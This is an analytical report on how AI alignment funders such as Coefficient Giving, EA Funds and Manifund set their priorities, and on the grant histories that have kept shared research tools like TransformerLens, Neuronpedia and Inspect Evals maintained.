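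Each officer should see only one version of a proposal, and the proposals should differ in other ways, such as team size, to make the experiment's purpose harder to guess. It would also help if the foundation promised to fund some of the officers' choices, picked at random, as Gneezy and colleagues did with their students.

If officers preferred a new tool to an old one with the same stated benefits, they might still be right, because they may know that applicants exaggerate. To find out, the foundation would have to fund some of the upkeep proposals its officers had rejected, chosen by lottery, and count the users of every tool in the lottery three years later. It could then compare the gain from upkeep with what the officers' preferred new tools had achieved for the same money.

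## Funding strategies of AI alignment funders

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. AI companies employ many of the researchers, and a few foundations, funds and public programmes pay for most of the work done in universities and non-profit groups. These funders have published a good deal about what they want to support and why, mostly in 2026, when their spending rose very quickly.

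### Who pays

The largest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what each funder gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026. Manifund appears in its own list because it runs a website where people fund AI safety projects. The share column shows each 2026 figure as a fraction of their total, about $1.85 billion.

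| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Share of 2026 | How it finds recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | 54% | Mostly its own research, some open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m | 13% | No application route |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | 11% | Advises large donors, occasional calls |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 5% | Mostly its own research |
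| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100m | 5% | Takes no unsolicited requests |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | 3% | Open rounds with part-time evaluators |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45m | 2% | Open rounds with part-time evaluators |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | 2% | No open application |
| Five smaller funders | $17m | $53m | 3% | Mostly open applications |

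Coefficient's share was about 72% in 2025 and is falling, even though its budget is more than doubling. Much of the fall is due to the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI and has not published a list of its safety grants. Excluding the foundation, Coefficient's share for 2026 would be 62%.

The figures are rough because they cover all of AI safety, including policy and training programmes, and count some money twice. They also include everything the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gives, although *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share at 86%. Moskovitz also gives money outside Coefficient. He is providing $29 million of SFF's $63 million main round. Most of the rest comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Moskovitz also tentatively pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. Adding those two Moskovitz sums brings the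 Moskovitz and Tuna share to about 56%.

Manifund's table leaves out public programmes. The main British one is the Alignment Project, run by the government's AI Security Institute. The institute received more than 800 applications for the first round, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), the fund has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. That averages £450,000 a project, and no award can exceed £1 million.

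Manifund also gives budgets to regrantors, people who award grants at their own discretion. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 22 regrantors, who have made 331 grants worth $5.1 million. One of the larger grants was $100,000 of bridge funding for Lyptus Research. Regrantors can therefore keep an existing project running, but their grants total only about 0.5% of what Coefficient expects to give this year.

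### Why a dominant funder might pay for upkeep

When one funder pays for most of a field, it also pays the salaries of most people who use the field's shared tools. Suppose the hypothetical tool from the theory of foundations' choices were an alignment tool. Three years of upkeep cost $300,000 and save users 11,700 hours, or about $26 per hour saved. If Coefficient paid for the upkeep and its grantees were 54% of the users, it would pay about $47 for each hour its grantees saved. A funder whose grantees were 3.5% of the users would pay more than $700 per hour.

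If a researcher's hour costs $100, a funder whose grantees make up more than about a quarter of the users gains more than it spends, even counting only the benefit to its own grantees. Assuming that each funder's share of users matches its share of the money, Coefficient is the only funder in the table above that threshold.

Most of these funders care about the whole field, so a small one would also count everyone's hours. The bigger obstacle for them is the hope that another funder will pay, and Coefficient has the least reason to hope for that.

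Small funders can reasonably assume that Coefficient has already considered any well-known tool, so if it hasn't, possibly nobody has. Coefficient's grantees also have less incentive than it does to repair a shared library, because each would gain only a fraction of the benefit.

Coefficient's staff also have little time for small grants. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI-focused grantmaking teams. To give out $1 billion a year, each would have to place about $23 million, or $500,000 in each of 46 working weeks. At that pace, a grantmaker could spend about three days on a $300,000 maintenance grant, including finding the tool, checking who uses it and judging whether somebody else would pay. A single $70 million grant would meet one person's target for three years.

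A large funder without the staff to assess many small grants can pay another organisation to choose them. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, counts Coefficient among its main donors. By November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants, averaging about $7,200, to people entering the field and to new projects. Manifund's profiles describe no equivalent for the upkeep of shared tools. A single $3 million grant to an organisation that maintained ten such tools would suit Coefficient's staffing much better than ten separate grants.

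### Grants for starting things

In August 2026 EA Funds, part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, closed its Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants since 2017, and opened the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds promises money that is "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure", typically in grants below $150,000. It invites applications from individuals, new organisations, and existing organisations with a new idea or project. Somebody who wants to keep a five-year-old library working would have to call that work a new project to fit any of these descriptions, and maintainers of research software already complain about having to do this.

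EA Funds explains the restriction as a division of labour. It thinks larger funders already serve established organisations well, but few of them can handle a first grant of $25,000. It expects most grants to achieve little and a few to succeed spectacularly.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) specialised in small, early projects, as does the fund replacing it, so the change is weak evidence of a turn towards novelty. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the departing head writes that the LTFF is closing because its managers had other work they valued more and because some of the grants they most wanted to make created legal difficulties for their parent charity. About $2.8 million of the remaining money will go to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million to the new fund. Manifund expects the new fund to give $4 million this year,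 about 0.2% of the field's total funding, so its rules alone can hardly shift the field towards novelty.

Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, which opened on 9 September 2026, seeks people to launch "ambitious AI safety initiatives" and offers a bounty for referring a successful founder. Coefficient argues that aviation, medicine and finance have accident investigators, trial regulators and auditors, while "critical, basic problems" in AI have no owner. It offers $200,000 to $2 million to test an idea, up to $20 million to launch an organisation, and up to $200 million or more to expand one.

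The terms favour novelty less than the launch did. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Coefficient Giving warns that some projects fit better inside an existing organisation and invites proposals for new teams there. Organisations with a strong record can apply for the largest grants, and anyone who does well with a first grant can apply for more funding before that grant runs out.

Arguably, no one is responsible for maintaining shared tools, so an organisation set up to do it might qualify for funding from Coefficient. Its founders would need to show a direct connection with catastrophic risk, because Coefficient automatically filters out submissions without one. They would also have to start a new organisation, or at least a new team, to get funding for maintenance.

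Eighteen months earlier, Coefficient's position was nearly the opposite. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months. Existing non-profit institutes could ask for general support, while new institutes and new teams at existing ones faced more checks and "a higher bar than other grants". None of the five grant types was specifically for maintaining software, but general support could have covered it.

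### Grants for keeping things going

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that its commitments for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and are on course to exceed $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone. Coefficient also launched Project Tailwind in the post, but the first change it described was more support for existing grantees "as they raise their ambitions".

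The post names four grants. Two, totalling $170 million, went to new organisations: $160 million for Resolution, which will do alignment research, and $10 million towards an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. The other two, totalling about $138 million, went to established groups. Redwood Research will get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, will get $68 million over three. Coefficient chose these as examples to be proud of, so the split may not match the rest of its grants.

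The two renewals also fund expansion. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity and adding new programmes, and Redwood is scaling up its research. An organisation that grows this fast can afford to repair its tools and datasets, but Coefficient says it is giving the money for what the organisation will do next. A modest request to keep doing the same thing well might not appeal to a funder that urges its grantees to bring bigger plans.

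Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* invites applications for "online infrastructure", but this is poor evidence that Coefficient wants to fund the maintenance of research software. The call gives discussion platforms as the example, alongside training, events and media, and the programme is not primarily for technical research. A software maintainer could still apply, since Coefficient will consider multi-year grants to organisations and encourages people to apply if they are unsure.

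### The money they expect

The funders are starting organisations mainly because they expect far more money soon. EA Funds cites an estimate by the writer Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what people intend to give away. If 5% of the lower figure went to AI safety, it would match everything on Manifund's list for 2026. Donors can't use money on that scale without organisations that can hire people and run projects, and these take years to build. EA Funds and Coefficient therefore both argue that it is better to spend now, so that later donors will have organisations to fund.

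Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme that now takes about 100 people per cohort. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that four regrantors gave the research group Timaeus $143,000 in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution.

The funders picked these successes themselves, and Manifund measures success partly by whether a bigger funder later gave money too. A large grant is a sign that an organisation impressed another grantmaker, but it may be weak evidence about its research. A fairer test would be to list every early grant from, say, 2019 to 2023 and count how many led to something researchers use.

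The expected money may also arrive late or be a small amount, and Coefficient acknowledges that nobody knows how much will come or when. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. New donors have appeared since, including the German investor Jan Beckers, who committed €50 million over three to seven years in September 2026, but the sums are still far smaller than Ransohoff's.

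Coefficient's other reason for urgency is that it thinks transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, may arrive within a few years. This fits poorly with its first reason, because a new organisation would then have little time to justify the effort of creating it, and existing teams with working tools look like the safer choice. Coefficient has set up a separate team to plan for that possibility and spreads its other bets across shorter and longer timescales, which is reasonable given the uncertainty about timing.

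Even if the expected money arrives, the argument supports funding new organisations rather than new tools. New organisations may use the existing tools, so each hour of maintenance helps more people. A funder planning for a field twice as large should expect to spend more on shared software as well.

### Renewals in a queue

Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in his letter that there is a tension between creating organisations and supporting existing ones. Both kinds of grant need time from the same scarce grantmakers, and new grantees need far more work per dollar at first but can achieve more later. He left each team to choose its own balance. The AI governance team had already closed its request for proposals in January 2026 so that staff could spend more time finding gaps and filling them.

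In a hiring post that spring, Coefficient Giving wrote that the shift to creating new grantees had gone well, but that each grantmaker it lacked usually meant millions of dollars went unspent for another year. The writer Scott Alexander, who has evaluated grants for SFF, replied that he could name five organisations that could each use an extra $10 million, including the evaluation group METR and MATS. He could not see why Coefficient needed so many more staff to assess such groups if SFF's part-time evaluators could do it in a month or two.

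A Coefficient employee offered several explanations. Some groups want money from other funders to avoid depending on Coefficient. Some could put more money to good use, but Coefficient has better options. Others had recently discovered that they could use more money, and Coefficient cannot reassess every grantee every few months. Still others were waiting for staff to consider a renewal or an expansion, and staff would not get to them soon. This last explanation supports the critics most directly. The employee added that, on at least one team, most of the time gained from new hires would probably go to strategy and finding founders.

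How much starting new organisations delays grant renewals depends on how long each task takes. If starting an organisation takes 20 weeks of staff time and a renewal takes two (both figures are guesses), each new organisation delays ten renewals. That may be worthwhile for a badly needed new auditor of AI companies, but it is much harder to defend if one of the ten groups loses its maintainer while waiting.

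Coefficient has since made renewals easier. By September a typical grant needed active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The Redwood and Epoch AI renewals show that Coefficient gets to some existing grantees, though those were probably the easiest to justify, since one decision moved about $70 million. The queue is a greater risk for small organisations. *We're Building grantmaking.ai*, which introduces a public database of funding opportunities, describes the established funders as best suited to large grants and repeat grantees, and small and early projects as outside their reach. On this account, small tools are at a disadvantage whether they are new or old.

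### Depending on one funder

A grantee whose main funder loses interest needs another one quickly. In February 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting carried an update saying that Coefficient was winding down its whole Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than it had announced. A tool maintained on such a grant would need a new funder in a field where Coefficient provides more than half of the money.

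The decline of the Long-Term Future Fund is a milder test of whether other funders step in. The fund made between 100 and 200 grants a year until 2024, but its public database shows only 20 for 2025. BlueDot and Lightcone Commons began making small grants in large numbers or large total amounts in 2026, so replacements came after about a year. However, both depend partly on Moskovitz's money and mostly look for applicants with something to start or expand. Giving What We Can, a charity that advises people on where to give, describes the same gap for donors in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026). It had relied on two funds for catastrophic risks since 2023, and both are closing. It approached eight possible replacements, but only one was ready for assessment, and that one works on nuclear weapons.

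### New organisations rather than new ideas

In late 2026, the stated policies of both Coefficient and the small funds favour new organisations, though Coefficient also funds very large expansions of groups it already trusts. The preference is recent, and the funders' reason for it could be right. By their own aims, it would be a mistake only if the delayed renewals were worth more than the new organisations, and they have published nothing that would let anyone compare the two.

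The funders' policies don't particularly favour new ideas. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy set a high bar for "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence" and for language models with more transparent designs, and acknowledged that its list of subjects leaned towards those its evaluators knew. Coefficient's hiring post sought organisations that would apply familiar ideas where nobody is applying them yet, such as extra independent auditors and a scorecard for AI companies. EA Funds is more open to unexpected proposals and expects some of its best grants to be ones it would never have thought to request, but it has little money.

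None of these funders rules out maintenance, but none of the policies described above names it as a goal. An organisation with general support can spend it on maintenance, while a tool with no organisation behind it depends on small grants, which mostly favour new work. Grant records could show whether this matters in practice, but they are incomplete. Manifund found that Coefficient's public database leaves out the $160 million Resolution grant, the Redwood renewal and the mathematicians' institute. According to *Announcing Trace*, Manifund's own database covers $2.8 billion in more than 4,500 grants, though Manifund's *Trace* (2026) warns that AI assigned most of the cause-area labels and that some totals are guesses. Researchers could use this database to count repeat grants to the same organisation, but they would still need the organisations' accounts to see how much of that money went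 on maintenance.

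## Grant histories of shared alignment research tools

Grant databases rarely record how much of a grant pays for upkeep, but there are enough public records to reconstruct how five tools shared by many alignment researchers kept going. TransformerLens, SAELens and Neuronpedia help researchers study what happens inside AI models, and Inspect and Inspect Evals help them test what the models can do. A government institute builds Inspect as part of its own work, while the other four have depended at some point on small grants or contracts lasting a few months.

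### TransformerLens

TransformerLens is a software library for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithms a model has learned by examining its internals. According to its documentation, it loads open language models and lets researchers record or change the models' internal activity as they run. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, created it but has not been involved for a while.

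By early 2024 the upkeep of TransformerLens had fallen behind. At the end of March, Joseph Bloom, an independently funded researcher who had been one of its two maintainers, asked the software engineer Bryce Meyer to take over. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer describes merging about 30 proposed changes from around 20 people in his first month, many of which had waited a long time for a reply. The list of bug reports and requests was still full. Meyer was working part-time and hoped to do the job full-time for at least a year.

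In the second quarter of 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund gave TransformerLens's future maintainer $50,000 for six months to build and improve open-source interpretability tools. This grant was not for the upkeep of TransformerLens, since he did not become its maintainer until about a year later. The fund reportedly gave him another $90,000 in April 2024 as primary maintainer. If so, it paid for the library's upkeep almost as soon as he took the job, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that alignment funders pay only for new things.

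By July 2025 Meyer needed money again. In Manifund's *TransformerLens Bridge Funding* (2025), he asked for $10,000 for two months of his own work and $3,000 for a contributor he was mentoring. He said that $30,000 in total would let him manage the library for the rest of the year. Nanda, who had suggested that Meyer apply, gave the first $13,000 from his regranting budget and disclosed that he had created the library and that his own projects would benefit. Two other regrantors added about $5,000. Together, the three regrantors gave less than two-thirds of the $30,000, though other donors may also have contributed.

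Meyer asked for money to finish TransformerBridge, a new way of loading models, rather than to fix bugs. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) explains why the library needed it. Earlier versions contained their own copy of every model design, so each new design took a lot of programming, and any difference from the original could cause errors. Support for new models fell behind, and requests for them piled up. TransformerBridge instead wraps the original code from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. It counts as new software, but its purpose was to reduce the work of maintaining the library, which is the kind of work that Britain's maintenance fund prefers. One supporter mentioned that Meyer also answered users' questions as a volunteer, but nobody asked for funding for that.

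Two months of funding was supposed to bring the new version to a public test release. The finished version appeared on 17 April 2026, about nine months after the request. In an update that seems to date from early 2026, Meyer reported that full-time development had funding "through the end of the year", presumably 2026, but he did not name the funder. Jonah Larson replaced him as primary maintainer in February 2026 because Meyer needed to step back. Larson does not say whether the funding passed to him.

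The handover shows a weakness in funding one maintainer at a time. Champion and Hill's work on Debian suggests that a package does best with one dedicated maintainer, but that person can leave even if funding continues. The TransformerLens handover worked because Larson had worked with Meyer in an earlier job, had followed the redesign since the summer of 2025 and had been contributing for several months. A funder who wants a tool to last might get more from paying for a few months of overlap between two maintainers than from extending one person's salary by the same amount.

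The new version works with about 9,000 models. Larson is also building a tool that uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to draft the code needed for each new model design, which should reduce the most expensive part of the work. Old research code still runs because the library translates old names into new ones, but Larson says these translations also need maintenance and may be removed in the next major version.

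The $18,000 from regrantors looks very small given how widely the library is used. A supporter of the request counted more than 500 public code repositories that relied on TransformerLens, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and the evaluation group METR. That comes to $36 per repository, so if a researcher's hour is worth $100, the grant would pay for itself by saving about 22 minutes on each one. Many of those repositories are probably inactive, and Meyer might have carried on part-time without the grant. Even if only one in ten still mattered, the grant would need to save less than four hours on each.

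### SAELens and Neuronpedia

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a language model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret, such as a feature that responds to one topic. SAELens, which Bloom started, is a library for training and studying these networks. Neuronpedia is a website where researchers can browse and search the features and test how they respond to text. Early in 2024, Bloom and Neuronpedia's founder, Johnny Lin, put about 295,000 pages of such results online.

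In July 2023, Bloom and Lin received early grants from Manifund of $25,000 and $2,500. Lin's Neuronpedia was then a game in which players guessed what individual neurons in a model respond to. The regrantor Austin Chen gave Lin the $2,500 after Lin had built a working version, and estimated that the building alone would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 at market rates. Chen was unsure whether the game would help AI safety, and another commenter could not see how naming neurons would be useful.

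Lin also received $25,000 from a funder named only as EV in the discussion. He wrote in his Manifund request that all of this money had run out by 9 February 2024 and that he was paying for the site himself. He said he was working more than 70 hours a week and doing all the programming, design and user support. He asked for $250,000 for the next year. About $90,000 would go on tax and $3,000 to $5,000 a month on servers and databases, with the rest for contractors and living costs. He called this amount close to the minimum needed to keep the site running.

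A website is more vulnerable to a gap in funding than a software library because it needs servers. Researchers could still download last year's version of TransformerLens if its funding stopped, but Neuronpedia would go offline if nobody paid for its servers. By Lin's figures, hosting alone would cost $36,000 to $60,000 a year.

The Long-Term Future Fund supported Neuronpedia later in 2024, and OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have also funded it. Manifund says researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic use it. Lin has closed his old request because it no longer reflects the site's situation. Chen calls his $2,500 grant one of the most prescient he has made.

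Lin's late applications also contributed to the gap. He had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund and OpenAI only a few days before he wrote that his money was gone. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) put the Long-Term Future Fund's median response time at 29 days for the period up to that month, so someone who applied as their money ran out could expect at least a month without funding. A fund that already supports a tool could avoid such gaps by asking about renewal three or four months before the grant ends.

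Neuronpedia is also a mixed example of funding for upkeep, because Lin was changing the site quickly and wanted money for new features as well as running costs. His early funders backed a new project, and others kept funding it once researchers relied on it. Maintainers complain that such continued funding is rare.

SAELens has less publicly visible funding. In August 2025 Nanda gave $6,800 to "SAELens and other Decode Research Projects". In 2024, according to his list of donations on Manifund, he had given $55,000 for four to six months of independent research on improving sparse autoencoders. The comparison is a little unfair, since the larger grant probably paid a full-time researcher and the smaller one topped up an organisation that may have had other donors. Still, the grants show the scale at which a regrantor who cares about research tools supports each kind of work.

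Bloom helped to maintain TransformerLens, started SAELens and supplied much of Neuronpedia's early data before the UK government's AI Security Institute hired him. He now leads work on model transparency there. In 2023, the security of all three tools depended partly on what he planned to do next.

### Inspect and Inspect Evals

Inspect is a framework for writing and running evaluations, which are tests of an AI model's abilities or safeguards. The AI Security Institute created it, and the institute's engineers develop it, so its upkeep does not depend on grants. The institute also has a strong reason to keep it working, because its researchers use it to test models. Most of the biological databases that lasted in Attwood and colleagues' study had the same advantage. Inspect has also received private money. In August and September 2025, the regrantor Marius Hobbhahn gave $20,000 towards three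 months of full-time work by an outside contributor.

Inspect Evals is a collection of ready-made tests that run on Inspect and cover subjects such as scientific knowledge, hacking and resistance to misuse. The institute launched it in November 2024 with Canada's Vector Institute and Arcadia Impact, a London organisation whose team maintains it. It had more than 90 tests by September 2025. Without it, researchers would often have to use code that authors released with their papers and then stopped maintaining.

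*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes the first eight months of work on the repository. Much of it is closer to replicating experiments than to fixing bugs. When somebody adds a test, the team runs leading models on part of it and checks that the scores are within 5% of the published ones. The scores often differ because authors leave out details such as the exact model settings, and someone then has to find the reason. The team also reads records of individual attempts to make sure that models are not failing because a tool is broken. People have to repeat the manual checks whenever the code for a test changes.

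Even checking costs money. Contributors should run a whole test where they can, but many use a random sample that costs no more than $100 or covers 10% to 20% of the questions. Abbas and colleagues admit that sampling can miss rare but important errors.

Outside help reduces the maintainers' work but also adds to it, because they must review contributions and keep every accepted test working. Arcadia Impact runs five-week groups in which a project manager supervises five to ten volunteer engineers who add new tests. A manager and another volunteer review each volunteer's plan before anyone writes the code. Other contributors can take on tests that the team has listed as wanted, and maintainers answer their questions and review their work.

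The AI Security Institute funded the project's development and maintenance, and Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, funded volunteer coordination. The foundation therefore paid mainly for growth, while the public body paid for upkeep. Abbas and colleagues do not give the amounts, so this split may be weak evidence of either funder's priorities.

The institute supported the team through a series of contracts worth about £110,000 in total between January and September 2025. The team asked to grow from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to three for the next three months, but the institute's budget limits and a new requirement to include value-added tax cut it to 1.2. The maintainers explained in Manifund's *Inspect Evals* (2025) that they needed at least 68 hours of engineering time a week to deal with most bug reports and proposed changes on schedule, and would have fewer than 45.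 They asked for $50,000 to cover the shortfall.

The team asked mainly for money for upkeep and did not present the work as innovation. They described response times, a growing number of users and tests that break when the software beneath them changes. A new version of Hugging Face software, for example, had stopped some tests from working. Other changes can alter a test's results without anyone noticing, which is worse when the test informs a judgement about whether a model is safe. The team also wanted to make the tests easier to modify and to run at large scale. Three regrantors provided the full $50,000 in October 2025.

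Five AI Security Institute staff members wrote in support of Inspect Evals. One called the collection "core to the work I do as a researcher", and another pointed out that the institute's American counterpart had based its version of a hacking test on the public one. They were recommending the tool to private donors in the same season that the institute reduced its maintenance budget. The likeliest explanation, rather than a taste for new projects, is that the people who benefited from Inspect Evals did not control the budget, and each of the other organisations that used it could hope that the institute would go on paying.

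The regrantors saw their gifts as a stopgap. Hobbhahn wrote that a large funder should provide hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and Nanda agreed that a larger funder should take over in the longer term. Manifund argues that its public grants give recipients a track record that helps them raise more later, and these comments could help in the same way. Generality Labs reportedly maintains the repository now. At the rate of the bridge grant, the extra capacity would cost about $200,000 a year, which is roughly what a Coefficient grantmaker must give away every two days to meet this year's spending targets.

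### Refused, or funded briefly?

The known payments to these maintainers covered short periods, but so did payments to many researchers. The table compares three grants for the tools with three grants for other work in the same field.

| Recipient | Described purpose | Amount | Length | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryce Meyer, 2023 | Build and improve interpretability tools | $50,000 | 6 months | $8,300 |
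| TransformerLens, 2025 | Finish a new way of loading models | $13,000 | 2 months | $6,500 |
| Inspect Evals, 2025 | Respond to users, fix and improve tests | $50,000 | 3 months | $16,700 |
| Alignment Ecosystem Development | Build and maintain AI safety websites | $99,330 | 12 months | $8,300 |
| Logan Smith | Create language model tools for alignment research | $40,000, repeated every 6 months for 2 years | 6 months at a time | $6,700 |
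| Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group | Research, course materials and mentoring | $737,000 | 24 months | $30,700 |

Smith's case shows that a researcher could also depend on successive six-month grants. The Long-Term Future Fund treated Meyer much like its other grantees. In a sample of 34 other grants it made from April to September 2023 with a stated length, 29 lasted six months or less. Most were for research or training.

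A short grant may harm a maintainer more than a researcher. A researcher can plan a paper that fits into six months and then apply again with the results, but a maintainer's work continues after the money runs out because users keep reporting bugs. Funders could therefore put shared tools at a disadvantage even if they offered everyone the same terms.

The largest grant in the table went to a research group. Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group* describes two years of support for work led by Atticus Geiger, including open-source teaching materials. Multi-year funding was therefore available in interpretability, and part of it went to a resource that others could use, but none of the known grants to the five tools lasted as long. Perhaps a group with a leader and a research programme is easier to fund for two years than a single engineer maintaining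 a library.

Funders' shortage of money explains some of the gaps. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) report in *May 2023 to March 2024* that the Long-Term Future Fund raised its standards several times because it had less money, and that the standards peaked around September 2023. Meyer's six-month grant would have ended around then or soon after. The fund accepted 50% of the applications it considered in detail in the period covered by the April 2023 report, and 24% over the next 11 months. A maintainer who asked for a renewal in late 2023 would have faced much worse odds than a year earlier, even from grantmakers who valued maintenance.

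The fund also raised its bar for interpretability grants in particular, because other organisations were now funding and hiring in that area. That is a sensible reason to support fewer new interpretability researchers but a poor reason to spend less on their tools, since each additional researcher hired elsewhere is another likely user of TransformerLens or Neuronpedia. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether the fund made an exception for shared software.

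The fund managers' account of the $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development is a rare record of grantmakers arguing over upkeep. The money paid for a year of building and maintaining about 15 websites and other services for people interested in AI safety. The manager who investigated the grant strongly supported it, but two others who examined it closely doubted that it met the fund's standard. They thought the team might be taking on too much and worried that work of uneven quality might put newcomers off. The account doesn't mention anyone objecting that the work was not new.

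The fund approved the grant after a vote. It generally leaned towards funding a project when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral, because enthusiasm seemed a better guide to rare successes than agreement. One manager, Oliver Habryka, supported this grant partly because he already believed that good infrastructure work often gives people a lot of help that is hard to see. The rule favoured maintenance here because he held that view, but it might otherwise be expected to hurt routine repairs, which few people find exciting.

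Manifund's 2025 grants show how much funding for shared tools can depend on one regrantor. Manifund lists 146 grants in that cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026 and gave out about $2 million. TransformerLens, SAELens and Inspect Evals together received about $75,000, or less than 4%. Adding the funding for an outside contributor to Inspect raises the share to almost 5%. Nanda, who created TransformerLens, gave about $39,500 of the $75,000. Without his grants, the three tools would have received roughly half as much unless somebody else had stepped in.

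Although the tools received a small share, regrantors did fund existing projects. In the same cycle they gave $135,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion sites LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and $115,000 to Apart Research, which asked for urgent help because its funding was about to end. They also gave $100,000 to a feature film about people gradually losing power to AI. Established organisations seem to have done well when they asked for money. The tools may have received less simply because their maintainers asked for less. The request for TransformerLens was $13,000 for two months, and Nanda met it in full.

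Meyer's part of that request was $5,000 a month, or $60,000 a year. As an engineer with more than 15 years' experience, he could probably have earned far more elsewhere. Lin had worked without pay, and Arcadia Impact had used its own budget to pay contractors when the institute's contract did not cover enough management time. All three were subsidising their funders and making the work look cheaper than it was, as charities do when they understate their overheads.

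The clearest complaint these histories support is about the length and timing of funding. Meyer and Lin both had to look for money again, and Lin's had already run out. The closest case to a refusal is Inspect Evals, where the institute turned down a request for a larger team and cut the existing one. No funder in these histories rejected a maintainer outright because the work was not new, but a maintainer who received nothing would be much less likely to appear in a public history.

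### What a full count would show

Five tools are too few to estimate a general rate, and these are not a random sample. They are well known because researchers still use them, and their maintainers either raised enough money or worked long enough without it to keep them going. A tool whose only developer gave up in 2023 may have left an old code repository and no funding page. The abandoned test code that Inspect Evals replaces shows that such cases exist, but not how many deserved more money.

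A researcher could avoid this problem by selecting tools based on past use rather than survival. They could list every shared tool that alignment papers relied on in 2022, follow all of them to the present, and match each one to grants in the databases of the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. For each grant they would record when it started, how long it lasted and when the next one began. They could then calculate the renewal rate and the typical gap between grants for tools, and compare both with the figures for research grants of similar size from the same funder.

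If funders renewed tool grants about as often as research grants, the claim that alignment funders neglect upkeep would look weak, at least for tools that had already won a first grant. If they renewed tool grants less often, the researcher would still have to check how many people used each tool when its funding ended, since some tools would have lost their users to better ones. The researcher would also have to compare long gaps in funding with application dates because, as Lin's case shows, a gap can arise when a maintainer applies too late as well as when a funder pays too late.

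A count of repeat grants would have to follow tools rather than people. TransformerLens has passed from Nanda to Bloom and a fellow maintainer, then to Meyer, then to Larson. A search for repeat grants to the same person would miss every one of these handovers and wrongly identify Meyer's 2023 grant as the library's first.

Public databases also omit rejected applications, so they cannot show how many maintainers sought funding and failed to get it. Some awards are missing too. Between May 2023 and March 2024, 13 of the Long-Term Future Fund's 141 grantees asked that their grants not be publicly reported, and those 13 received about a tenth of its money. The year of full-time funding that Meyer announced has no named funder. Grant databases also exclude salaries and contracts, such as the AI Security Institute's contracts for Inspect Evals, so Inspect itself, the most securely funded of the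 five tools, would look almost unfunded. A useful count would therefore require asking each maintainer who, if anyone, paid them each month.
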